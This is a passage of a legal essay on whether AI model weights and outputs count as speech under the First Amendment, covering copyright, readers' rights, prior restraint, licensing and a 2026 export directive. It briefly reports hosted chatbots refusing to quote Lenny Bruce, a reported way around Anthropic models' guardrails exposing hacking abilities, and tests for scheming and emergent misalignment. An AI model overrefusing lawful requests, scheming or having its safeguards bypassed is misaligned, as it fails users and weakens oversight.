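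Someone looking at a weights file can't tell whether the developer trained the model on Fox News, MSNBC or chess games. By contrast, a photograph shows what the photographer chose, an anthology shows which poems the editor liked, and social media users can see the posts that survive moderation. A model developer's editorial choice becomes visible only when somebody runs the model, which suggests that the outputs communicate it, rather than the weights. Salib argues in a law-review article that even the outputs have no protected speaker behind them.

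Paradis's point about ingredients has a similar gap. If a recycling plant pulped a carefully chosen library into cardboard, the First Amendment would not protect the boxes. Weights keep far more of their ingredients than cardboard does, but then the claim to protection has to rest on what survives in the file and how people can access it, rather than on the quality of the original material.

### The missing author in copyright law

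Copyright lawyers have asked a similar question, since American copyright also requires a human author. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) conclude that copyright probably does not protect weights. The US Copyright Office says a person must exercise creative control over a work and actually form its expressive elements. It compares a user's prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist, who decides how to carry them out. Henderson and Lemley think developers are in much the same position as the user, because they assemble data and adjust methods while the training process determines the weights. They add that weights are largely functional and that copyright does not cover a "method of operation".

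Copyright protects object code even though almost nobody can read it, because, as Henderson and Lemley explain, it derives from source code that a programmer wrote by hand. Model weights have no equivalent human-written original.

Henderson and Lemley's analysis weakens Paradis's argument about curation most, because he borrows the idea of protected "selection and arrangement" from copyright. Copyright protects a compilation only if somebody selected its contents with a little creativity. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, and filter it automatically. Henderson and Lemley doubt that taking everything available on the internet counts as creative selection, or that any copyright in a dataset would carry over to the model.

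However, a file can be speech without being copyrighted. Shakespeare's plays are out of copyright and facts were never copyrightable, but Congress can't ban people from publishing *Hamlet* or Ohio's population figures. Henderson and Lemley expressly leave the First Amendment question aside and note that First Amendment protection may require a different degree of human control than copyright does. Their argument shows only that the weights may have no owner, which is some evidence that nobody wrote them.

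An AI company that called its weights an encoded library to win a free-speech case would help the authors suing it for copyright infringement, because AI companies tend to argue in those suits that models only rarely store the works they learned from. The two positions aren't strictly contradictory, since a file can represent the patterns in a million books without holding a copy of any of them. Courts have found the distinction hard to apply. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy of its training pictures, because they did not store them. A week later a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained copies of several German song lyrics.

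### Reading the numbers

The best objection to the claim that unreadable files express nothing is that it would also apply to music files. An MP3 must be decoded before anyone can hear the song, but a government that banned the file because of the song would obviously be restricting speech. Digital photographs need a decoder too. CDT quotes a remark from *Corley* that a novel written in ones and zeros would have the same constitutional status as one in English. Paradis asks why an encoding should lose its protection just because the decoder is a language model.

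One objection to comparing model weights to an MP3 is that an MP3 decodes to a single recording that somebody made, while a language model produces a different text for each prompt, including texts that contradict each other and texts its developer never imagined. Paradis concedes that language models abstract their data far more than ordinary compression does and don't usually convey discrete ideas, but he says nothing in current doctrine makes this matter. It is still a reason to doubt the analogy. A large language model resembles a recording in that it holds traces of particular texts, but people mostly use it as they would a piano, which can play nearly anything.

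The claim also fails for small models. Anyone who knows the junk-mail filter's two inputs can read its weights, 0.8 and −1.5, as a finding that exclamation marks suggest junk and that previous correspondence more strongly suggests the opposite. Economists and doctors publish tables of numbers like these in journals, and nobody doubts that the tables are speech. Rozenshtein's demonstration was a little unfair because he printed the random weights of an untrained model. He says trained weights would have been just as opaque, which is true of a sizable neural network but not of a model like the filter.

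Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside trained models, have also made some progress with large ones. In 2024, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein wrote that leading experts had needed months and a lot of computing power just to begin unpacking a medium-sized model. In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at some of its answers. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found that it used an internal representation of Texas to reach "Austin". Replacing that representation with the one for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". The method gave them satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

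That work mostly examined a model in operation. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI came closer to reading the weights in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). They trained small models while forcing nearly all the weights to zero, which left few enough connections for a person to follow. One of the circuits they mapped determines whether a string in Python code ends with a single or a double quotation mark. Models trained this way need much more computation than equally capable ordinary models, so hardly anyone would release one for practical use.

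The claim that no human can read weights is therefore no longer strictly true, since experts can read parts of some models with special tools and a lot of effort. But this changes the legal argument less than it might seem, because learning something from an object doesn't make the object a message. A geologist can learn a valley's history from its rocks, though nobody put them there to tell her about it. Likewise, nobody at Anthropic wrote the Texas representation for a reader to find.

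The research could help publishers in a different way. Interpretability researchers need weights to study, and they share models so that others can check their results. A researcher who released a small model with a paper on its circuits could offer the kind of evidence that helped Bernstein, by showing that people in the field use the file to exchange scientific ideas. That evidence would also help under the Third Circuit's factors. A company releasing a chatbot for customers to run would have a much weaker case under those factors.

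### Data that works like a program

Paradis's distinction between data and instructions describes the file correctly but is less informative about what the file does. The software that runs a language model is fairly short and mostly generic, and much the same software can run a model that writes sonnets and a model that writes malware. Almost everything that distinguishes the two models is in the weights. So even though weights are data, they are unlike a table of prescribing records, which has no effect until somebody reads it.

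Opponents of protection also overstate their case. Rozenshtein writes in one place that weights work "solely" as instructions and in another that they do so "primarily". Only "primarily" is defensible, because interpretability researchers study weights to learn how models work. But that word raises the question of how functional weights must be to lose protection if they are also slightly expressive. Rozenshtein would protect code only where its expressive role outweighs its functional one, and Trevino and Nikolich's word "predominantly" suggests a similar test. That test is not the law in the Sixth Circuit after *Junger*, and the Third Circuit has not said how much expression a file needs.

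Taken literally, the *Spence* test would exclude a great deal of art. In *Hurley* (1995), a case about who could march in Boston's St Patrick's Day parade, the Supreme Court observed that a rule requiring a particularized message would not protect the paintings of Jackson Pollock, the music of Arnold Schoenberg or the nonsense verse of "Jabberwocky". Paradis relies on the same idea when he notes that music has no literal meaning. A court could therefore protect weights without finding a message in them, if it first accepted that they belong with paintings and music.

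But a court would have good reasons not to accept that. Pollock's audience looks at the canvas and Schoenberg's listens to the notes, so each experiences the work even if nobody can summarise it. People who download weights hardly ever experience the numbers. They experience conversations that they and the model produce later. For a large general-purpose model that a company releases for people to run, the case against direct protection is stronger than the case for it, even allowing for the exaggerations in its premises. It is much less convincing as a rule about weights in general.

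### Five hard cases

A 2024 reply to Rozenshtein on Alec Muffett's blog was little more than a prediction that people would be printing weights on T-shirts by 2026, as opponents of the encryption rules had done with a short program in the 1990s. The junk-mail filter has few enough weights to print on a shirt. Opponents of protection have to concede that such a shirt is speech, since the wearer is making a point and a reader can work out what the numbers do. But they can deny that it tells us much about large models, since a model with 7 billion weights would need seven million shirts at a thousand numbers per shirt. Supporters can fairly ask how many parameters a model must have before its weights stop being speech. There is no such number, but courts regularly draw lines across gradual differences, and in *Karn* the government had already treated a printed program differently from the same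 program on a disk.

Suppose someone trains a model until it recites an entire novel. If it does nothing else, opponents should concede, because the file is then only a book in an unusual format. The harder case is a general-purpose model that happens to have memorised a novel. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper et al., 2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B memorised the first Harry Potter book almost entirely. Supporters can say that banning the file bans a copy of the book. Opponents will answer that engraving a poem on a rifle doesn't exempt the rifle from gun laws, and that anyone who wants the novel can have it as text. That answer works as long as the government's reason for the ban has nothing to do with the novel.

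The best case for Paradis is a model that a political party has tuned to voice its platform, because the party has a message and voters who talk to the model will understand it. Henderson and Lemley note that researchers have already trained models to take particular political viewpoints by collecting text with those views and adjusting the weights until the model tended to produce them. Both sides agree that a legislature could not ban the party's model for its politics, but they disagree about whether a general limit on powerful models could apply to it. Opponents of protection would say that the party can still publish its platform or give it as written instructions to a model that remains legal. Supporters have to show that the tuned weights express something those alternatives don't, which may be difficult because written instructions often work well for changing the views a model expresses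 without changing its weights.

Protein-folding models, which predict a protein's shape from its sequence, are not trained on speech. Paradis sets them aside and assumes they get whatever protection scientific data gets. A supporter of protection could still cite *Sorrell* and argue that the weights contain information about nature. An opponent would have to explain why a published table of protein measurements is speech but a model fitted to the same measurements is not, probably by arguing that people read the table but run the model. Oddly, under Paradis's approach, a potentially dangerous specialised biological model would have a weak claim to protection, while a chatbot with the same biological skills would have a strong one because it was also trained on novels and newspapers.

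Finally, someone might post weights to defy a ban, with a statement calling the ban tyranny. Rozenshtein accepts that the First Amendment would apply, because the act of posting would then convey a message. The protester would probably lose anyway, as O'Brien did. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein compare such a ban to one on outdoor fires in a dry year, which can lawfully stop protesters from burning effigies. The government could also cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Supreme Court held that conduct doesn't become expressive merely because somebody explains it in words. On that view, only the statement is speech, and the protester can still publish it without the weights. Supporters of protection would have a stronger argument if other people had posted the same weights and officials had prosecuted only the protester, because the reason for the prosecution would then look related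 to the message.

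## Whether people have a right to weights as tools for speaking and reading

A government that banned printing presses would be restricting speech, even though a press communicates nothing by itself. Defenders of open weights can similarly argue that even if a weights file contains no message, its owner may use it to draft letters, translate articles or get questions answered, and a ban would make those things harder.

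The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983). Minnesota taxed the paper and ink that publications consumed but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only the largest newspapers owed anything. The Minneapolis Star's publisher paid about two-thirds of the total. The Court struck down the tax even though nobody had shown that legislators wanted to punish the newspaper for its views. It reasoned that a state that can tax the press separately from everyone else can influence what newspapers print by threatening to raise the tax.

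Speakers don't get this protection for everything they need. Newspapers pay the same sales tax as other businesses, and in *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986) the Court held that the First Amendment did not stop New York from closing a bookshop over prostitution on the premises. The closure law applied to any building, while the ink tax fell almost entirely on newspapers.

A ban on language models looks more like the ink tax, since language models produce only text. But much of that text is computer code or commands for other software, which people may never read. A ban on protein-design models would hardly burden readers and writers.

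### The right to receive information

The argument also relies on a right to read. In *Martin v. Struthers* (1943), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Thelma Martin, a Jehovah's Witness who had handed out leaflets door to door in an Ohio town that forbade it. The Court held that the First Amendment protects receiving literature as well as distributing it, and that each householder should decide whether to open the door.

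*Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) is more useful for AI because the sender was a foreign government. Federal law required the Post Office to hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont sued over an issue of the *Peking Review*, and the Court struck down the requirement because it burdened his rights as a reader. It did not need to decide whether the Chinese government had any rights. *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, 2023) argues that if Americans may read the words of a sender without First Amendment rights, they should also be free to read those of a computer program without such rights. It adds that a ban on reading Aristotle would violate the First Amendment even though the dead have no constitutional rights.

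Three weeks before *Lamont*, the Court decided *Zemel v. Rusk*, in which the State Department had refused to validate a man's passport for a trip to Cuba. He wanted to see conditions there for himself and claimed a First Amendment right to do so. The Court rejected the claim, reasoning that people have no First Amendment right to enter the White House, even though keeping them out limits what they can learn. So the right to receive information covers communications, but not every experience that teaches somebody something. A language model's answer is text, so it seems more like the *Peking Review* than a trip to Cuba.

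Salib accepts that readers have some right to AI outputs but thinks it is weak. He relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which American academics invited a Belgian Marxist to speak and the government refused him a visa. The Court acknowledged the academics' interest in hearing him but required little more than a legitimate reason for the refusal. Cass Sunstein, another law professor, thinks the case turned on the government's special power over immigration. Salib answers with *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), in which the Court upheld a California rule against journalists choosing particular prisoners for face-to-face interviews. *Pell* did not involve immigration, but as in *Mandel*, the speakers lacked the right in question and the Court deferred to the government.

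*Lamont* is hard to fit into this account, because Lamont won even though the Court considered only his rights as a reader. The decisions are easier to reconcile based on what the government was doing. The postal law singled out political propaganda, while California was trying to keep order in its prisons. *Mandel* is the exception, since the immigration statute targeted communist doctrine, and even Salib acknowledges that the case may be unusual in this respect. On this reading, a ban on models that praise communism would fail under *Lamont*, but a ban on models that can attack power grids would have a good chance of surviving.

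### Video games and the dispute over outputs

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. It reasoned that games, like books and films, communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, and that letting players influence the story doesn't change this. The Court did not consider whether anyone could read the compiled code on the disc. Rozenshtein, who denies that weights are speech, accepts that a government couldn't get around *Brown* by banning the disc, and that limits on weights might violate users' rights in the same way.

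But *Brown* protects the disc because it holds a game that a studio wrote. To apply the decision to weights, a court must first decide whether a model's outputs deserve similar protection. *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* (Aswad 2026) describes scholars as divided over whether users' rights are enough to protect those outputs.

Volokh and colleagues think a model's answers are probably protected speech. They find it hard to say whether a developer "speaks" through answers that nobody at the company has seen, but they think courts may never need to decide, because users have a right to read the answers and also use AI to create speech of their own. Several appeals courts have recognised a right to film police officers in public because people can publish the footage afterwards. On this view, AI deserves as much protection as a camera, since both are tools for creating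 speech and a user chooses the prompt much as a photographer chooses where to point the camera.

Salib objects that people prompt a model to get something they haven't thought of. If someone asks a friend for a joke, the joke is not the asker's speech, and Salib thinks the same is true when someone asks a chatbot. He argues that the chatbot's output is not the developer's speech either, just as a child's remarks are not the parents' speech. But he accepts that a model is a tool for speech when it fixes an essay's spelling or suggests an outline, and he would apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that restrict such tools.

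That puts him closer to Volokh's group than their conclusions suggest. Intermediate scrutiny can be demanding. In 2012 a federal appeals court in Chicago found that an Illinois ban on recording conversations would probably fail it when applied to people recording the police. And Volokh and colleagues don't claim that every law affecting a camera must pass strict scrutiny.

Salib's approach works less well for laws that identify forbidden outputs by subject. He cites *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), in which the Court treated a zoning rule for adult cinemas as content-neutral because the city's purpose was to prevent crime nearby. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), however, the Court held that a law that distinguishes speech by subject on its face is content-based even if its purpose is innocent. A law against models that explain how to grow a pathogen would probably be content-based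 under *Reed*.

Some writers would give users even less. In *Intentionally Unintentional*, Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue that large general-purpose models have no intention to communicate, so their outputs aren't speech and users have at most a weak right to receive them. Mark calls the appeal to listeners perhaps the most compelling argument for protection, but replies that hearing a tree fall doesn't turn the crash into speech. The comparison fits language models poorly, because developers build them to produce sentences that people will understand. But it does show that having an audience isn't enough to make something speech, so Volokh and colleagues still need a reason to treat a model's sentences as communication when nobody meant them.

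Barthold thinks the effect on the reader is reason enough, and he would apply strict scrutiny to most laws about what models may say. He also rejects officials' claim that readers are entitled only to what remains after the state regulates the supplier. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Court threw out a bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book because the law let the city convict him without proving he knew what was in it. A bookseller facing that risk would stock only books he had read, and customers would lose access to other lawful books. A website that hosts thousands of models could make a similar argument against a law holding it responsible for all of them.

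### The Garcia order and the cases after it

The dispute reached a federal court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*, and she sued the chatbot's developer and Google. The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that users have a First Amendment right to receive what the chatbot produces.

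In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let Character Technologies rely on its users' rights, but said she was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that its chatbot's outputs were speech. The company had compared its product to video games and other protected media. Conway replied that the comparison depended on how a chatbot resembles those media, and that the company hadn't explained why words "strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) are speech, according to Courthouse News.

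*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, calls this clearly wrong because stringing words together is speech. It also suggests that the defendants ran into trouble by emphasising listeners. This let them avoid calling themselves publishers, which could have hurt them in a defamation case, but it left the judge wondering who was speaking. People who want to download weights would face the same difficulty, since they would be relying on their rights as readers.

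The order is weak authority for either side. Conway decided only whether the lawsuit could continue, and the case later settled, so she never returned to the question. Her ruling would not have bound other judges anyway. As of early December 2026, no appeals court is known to have decided whether a language model's outputs are speech.

One may have to do so soon. In July 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI challenged Minnesota's nudification law, arguing that the First Amendment protects the tools (Stan 2026, *xAI sues Minnesota over the first US ‘nudify’ ban*). The case has reached the Eighth Circuit. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, expects it to depend on whether a state can hold AI companies liable regardless of their state of mind, which is close to the issue in *Smith*. The court could decide that without saying much about the rights of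 people who use general-purpose models. In a lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University, a victim's widow argues that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI from her claim that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

### Whether access through the cloud is enough

Rozenshtein replies that even if courts recognise a right to use AI for reading and writing, that right wouldn't extend to weights, because most users, including the hundreds of millions who use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, never handle them. A ban on open weights wouldn't affect those hosted services, which are higher quality than anything most people could run at home.

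Few people have argued in detail that users need their own copies of the weights. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) told the Commerce Department that the First Amendment limits restrictions on using open models as well as on publishing them, and that open models particularly benefit non-profits like the Institute. In a footnote on *Stanley v. Georgia*, a case about obscene films that a man kept at home, Barthold says people should be free to use a language model in private. Because people can also use a hosted model such as ChatGPT at home, the argument for a private copy has to rest on what a hosted service can do to its users.

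An AI company can keep a record of its users' conversations. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because newspapers suing the company wanted them as evidence. Someone asking about an illness or an affair may prefer a model that runs offline on a laptop. *Lamont* helps the argument for a right to such a model, because the Court thought that having to ask officials for the *Peking Review* would deter people from reading it. But the government doesn't have an AI company's records unless officials obtain them, and courts can restrict that directly, as the Colorado Supreme Court did in 2002 when it refused to let police search a bookshop's records to find out who had bought two books on making drugs.

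A hosted service can also refuse lawful requests. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, describes asking ChatGPT and Gemini for examples of the language that got the comedian Lenny Bruce into trouble. Both praised his importance to free speech and then declined to quote him. Bruce's routines are easy to find elsewhere. Refusals matter more to a novelist who wants help with a murderer's monologue, since that text doesn't exist yet.

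Finally, users can lose a hosted model overnight, as they did when Anthropic shut down Mythos and Fable in June 2026 to comply with the Trump administration's order. In September, Florida asked a court to keep minors off ChatGPT, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). Officials can cut off millions of readers by pressuring one company, but not if the readers have their own copies. This is the most persuasive reason for wanting a private copy, because the First Amendment restrains the government. The other two problems, logging and refusals, come mostly from private companies, which are free to do both. A user could still connect these problems to the government by arguing that a ban on weights leaves no way to avoid those companies.

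### How courts judge the alternatives

When a content-neutral law restricts the time, place or manner of speech, courts ask whether it leaves "ample alternative channels" for communication. Salib thinks AI safety laws would easily pass this test, because people would still have word processors, social media and AI systems that don't threaten anyone's life.

Courts often accept alternatives that are worse than what the law took away. The cinema owners in *Renton* complained that little of the land still open to them was for sale or suitable for a cinema, and the Court said they had to fend for themselves in the property market like everyone else. In *Pell* it counted letters and family visits as other ways for prisoners to communicate their views to the outside world. These decisions favour Rozenshtein, since a chatbot subscription is easier to get than land for a cinema.

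But the existence of an alternative doesn't always satisfy the Court. In *City of Ladue v. Gilleo* (1994), a Missouri suburb had banned most signs at private homes, and Margaret Gilleo wanted to put one in her window opposing war in the Persian Gulf. The city said she could use leaflets, letters or newspaper advertisements instead. The Court unanimously disagreed, partly because a sign at home is unusually cheap and convenient, and partly because Americans have long valued liberty in the home. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the state's highest court had upheld a law keeping registered sex offenders off social media, suggesting alternatives that included a recipe-sharing site. The Supreme Court struck the law down. Even in *Mandel*, it refused to say that the academics' interest in meeting their guest disappeared because they could read his books or telephone him.

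The government's best recent precedent is *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025). Congress had ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it shut down in the United States, where it had about 170 million users. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law because the government feared that China would collect Americans' data. That reasoning would not work well against a Chinese open-weight model running offline, which sends nothing to China. Officials seeking to restrict such a model would need to show some other danger.

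The strength of a challenge depends largely on how many models the ban covers. If it covers only models above a certain size, people can still run smaller ones on their own laptops, without logs and without anyone able to switch them off. A challenger would have to explain why reading or writing requires the larger model, and most people would struggle to. A ban on all open weights would leave no private alternative, so *Gilleo* would be a real obstacle for the government.

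The choice of challenger also matters. Dean Ball, quoted by thezvi, has asked who outside the AI companies could bring such a case and which facts would best show that using frontier AI is protected expression. A newspaper that uses an open-weight model to search leaked documents would be a good candidate. A hosted chatbot is a poor substitute if the newspaper must keep a source's identity off other companies' servers. The newspaper could also cite *Minneapolis Star*, arguing that the state has taken away a publisher's tools.

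## Banning or licensing the publication of weights

A government that wants to keep a model out of private hands has its best chance before the developer publishes the weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that the developer loses control of the weights once they are published. But if weights are speech, a rule that stops publication in advance is the kind of speech restriction American courts distrust most.

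Courts generally prefer to let people publish and punish them afterwards if the publication was illegal. Someone who expects to be prosecuted can still publish and then argue the case to a jury, but someone ordered not to publish has to stay silent while the lawyers argue. A judge can usually punish anyone who disobeys such an order, even if a higher court later finds it unconstitutional.

### The Pentagon Papers and the hydrogen bomb

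In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court held that prior restraints are presumptively unconstitutional, but said that a government at war could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships. The Nixon administration tested the limits of that exception in June 1971, when it asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* from continuing to publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. In *New York Times v. United States*, the Supreme Court refused by six votes to three.

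The six justices agreed on little beyond the result. The test that lawyers usually quote comes from Justice Stewart, who was not convinced that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Only Justice White joined Stewart's opinion, but the newspapers would have lost without those two votes. Mark and Scher nonetheless treat Stewart's test as the Court's own standard.

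White also warned that the government might be able to prosecute the newspapers after publication on facts that would not justify an order blocking it. The same distinction applies to weights. If Congress simply made publishing them a crime, a court would ordinarily apply strict or intermediate scrutiny. The much heavier presumption against prior restraints would apply if a judge ordered a particular developer not to publish, or if developers needed an official's permission first.

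The government did win an order against publication in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article titled "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It". Its author, Howard Morland, had worked out the bomb's design from public sources and interviews. But under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons design is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. The act also let the government ask for such an order, which no statute had done for the Pentagon Papers.

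Judge Robert Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement from Morland's article. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner, so he blocked publication. About six months later another newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. No appeals court ruled on the order, so it binds nobody today.

A government that wanted to block a dangerous model would have one advantage over the government in *Progressive*. Morland's readers would still have needed a weapons programme to build a bomb, while a model that can break into computer networks needs only a computer to run on. But the danger would be harder to prove. People in 1979 knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas Mark and Scher, writing in September 2025, accept that nobody had shown AI causing comparable destruction. They conclude that a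 prior restraint on AI research would need hard evidence. The evidence on hacking has become stronger since then, but a judge would want evidence about the particular model and a reason to think that blocking it would help. An order would become pointless once someone else published an equally capable model, as Warren's did when others published similar information.

### What a licensing scheme needs

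Licensing is a milder form of prior restraint, because the official may say yes. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland agreed that the censors would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction because of how the scheme worked. A cinema owner whose film the censors rejected had to sue them, could not show the film in the meantime, and had no assurance of a quick ruling. The Court set three requirements:

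1. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time whether to grant a licence or go to court.
2. The court must rule promptly, and any restraint before then must be brief and only preserve the status quo.
3. The censor must bear the burden of proving that the film is unprotected.

The Court gave two reasons for putting the burden on the censor. A censor's job is to censor, so he is likely to care less about free expression than a judge would. And many cinema owners would drop a film rather than pay for a lawsuit.

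Other decisions require licensing laws to set clear standards. A law that lets a regulator refuse any model it considers "unsafe" would be much more vulnerable to challenge than one that names a test and a score. The encryption rules in *Bernstein* had neither clear standards nor adequate procedures.

The maximum time allowed is uncertain. In 1971 the Court read deadlines into a customs law on obscene imports, giving officials 14 days to start a court case and judges 60 days to finish it. A regulator on that timetable would have two weeks to test a model and decide whether to sue. Courts might allow longer for a large model than for photographs, and a statute could require developers to hand over their own test results before the review period begins.

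*Freedman* does not apply to every licensing scheme. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court upheld a permit rule for gatherings of more than fifty people in Chicago's parks. Because the rule was content-neutral, the city did not have to go to court each time it refused a permit. Mark and Scher conclude that content-neutral schemes don't need the procedural safeguards at all, which slightly overstates the decision, because the Court still required standards clear enough for a judge to review a refusal.

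Mark and Scher think a law could meet all these requirements by licensing AI the way American regulators approve aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. A developer would have to show that a model is safe before training it, releasing its weights or selling access to it. They call this "far from censorship" because the tests would look for dangerous conduct, such as scheming, rather than for opinions. But they acknowledge that most tests examine text, and that training a model to pass them could change its output on other subjects. In an experiment they cite, some models trained to write insecure code gave malicious answers in conversations unrelated to code.

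Their contrast with censorship is also less reassuring than it sounds, because Maryland's film board had an orderly process too, and the Court objected to that process. Mark and Scher are more cautious in their practical advice, which is that lawmakers should assume models have strong First Amendment protection and draft the law accordingly. They see administrative law as the bigger obstacle to licensing, since an agency would need new powers from Congress and might then write rules too slowly to keep up with AI.

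Vagle's advice to build First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme for weights is sound. Without them, a court that decided weights are speech could strike down the whole scheme in its first lawsuit, and developers could publish whatever they liked while Congress wrote another. If courts decide that weights aren't speech, including the protections will only have caused the government some unnecessary trouble.

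The safeguards carry the risk that a regulator will miss its deadline and the developer will publish a model that nobody can recall. *Freedman* reduces this risk by allowing a brief restraint while a court decides, but only if the regulator has enough evidence to start a case in time.

### The June 2026 directive

In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed a licence requirement, with almost none of these safeguards, on two AI models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had reportedly told senior officials about a way around the guardrails on Anthropic's models that gave access to their full hacking abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic, however, said it had seen only a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix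 its flaws, and that the flaws were minor and already public, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which his department uses to tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for certain exports. The letter required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States, could have access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis strange. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order also applied to Canadians and Britons.

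Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, and breaking export rules can carry up to twenty years in prison, according to Business Law Today (2026). Anthropic therefore shut down both models for everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models.

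Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It had built its product on Fable 5, and some of its programmers were Canadians working from Canada. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" because it could never regain ground lost to competitors during the shutdown, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It argued that the directive exceeded the government's powers under the export-control and emergency-powers statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It asked the court to cancel the directive and said it would seek an order suspending it in the meantime.

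The government relented before any judge ruled. On 26 June it sent a second letter allowing selected partners, more than a hundred American companies and government agencies, to use Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed restricted. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that the administration lifted the limits on both models on 30 June after a review. Legion then dropped its suit, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", a question no court has answered.

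The dispute concerned access to models that ran on Anthropic's servers and whose weights the company had kept private. This made the government's case harder. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software from abroad is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. A bill in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that it didn't already have it. The government's best reply is that foreign laboratories can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train a rival on the answers. The Harvard essay doubts that this is enough, because the export rules don't treat the mere possibility of extracting a technology as a release of it. It accepts that giving a foreigner the weights probably is a release.

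A similar letter forbidding a developer to post weights would therefore have a better basis in export law. If weights are speech, though, it would be very hard to defend under *Freedman*. Anthropic had no notice, no published standard to meet and no deadline for a decision, and Legion had to start the court case itself. (A separate dispute, over the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, is a retaliation case, in which a federal judge ruled in August 2026 that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism, as Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, reported.)

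### Exemptions for published material

Export rules already treat published files differently from private ones. They exclude software that its owner has made available to the public without restricting who may pass it on. An owner can do this by posting the file on a website that anyone can visit. The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic might have used this exclusion, but the exclusion fits open weights much better than secret ones.

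Because of the exclusion, a developer might, oddly, need a licence to send weights privately to one laboratory in Beijing but not to post them publicly, where that laboratory and everyone else could get them. Private transfers can lead to prosecution. Mark and Scher mention a 2008 case in which an engineer was charged with illegally exporting software that simulates a nuclear reactor. He argued that code is speech, but a federal court in Arizona let the charges stand.

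The Biden administration kept this distinction when it wrote the first export controls on weights. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). That was about twice the computing used to train the most advanced models at the time. The rule exempted open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computing than it would take to match the best open-weight model, presumably because there is little point in restricting a model when anyone can download an equally capable one. This second exemption would have covered more closed models as open models improved.

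A company could not avoid the rule just by starting from an open model and keeping its improved version private. The new version needed a licence if the extra training used more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the total, whichever was higher. For a model at the 10²⁶ threshold, the two figures were the same.

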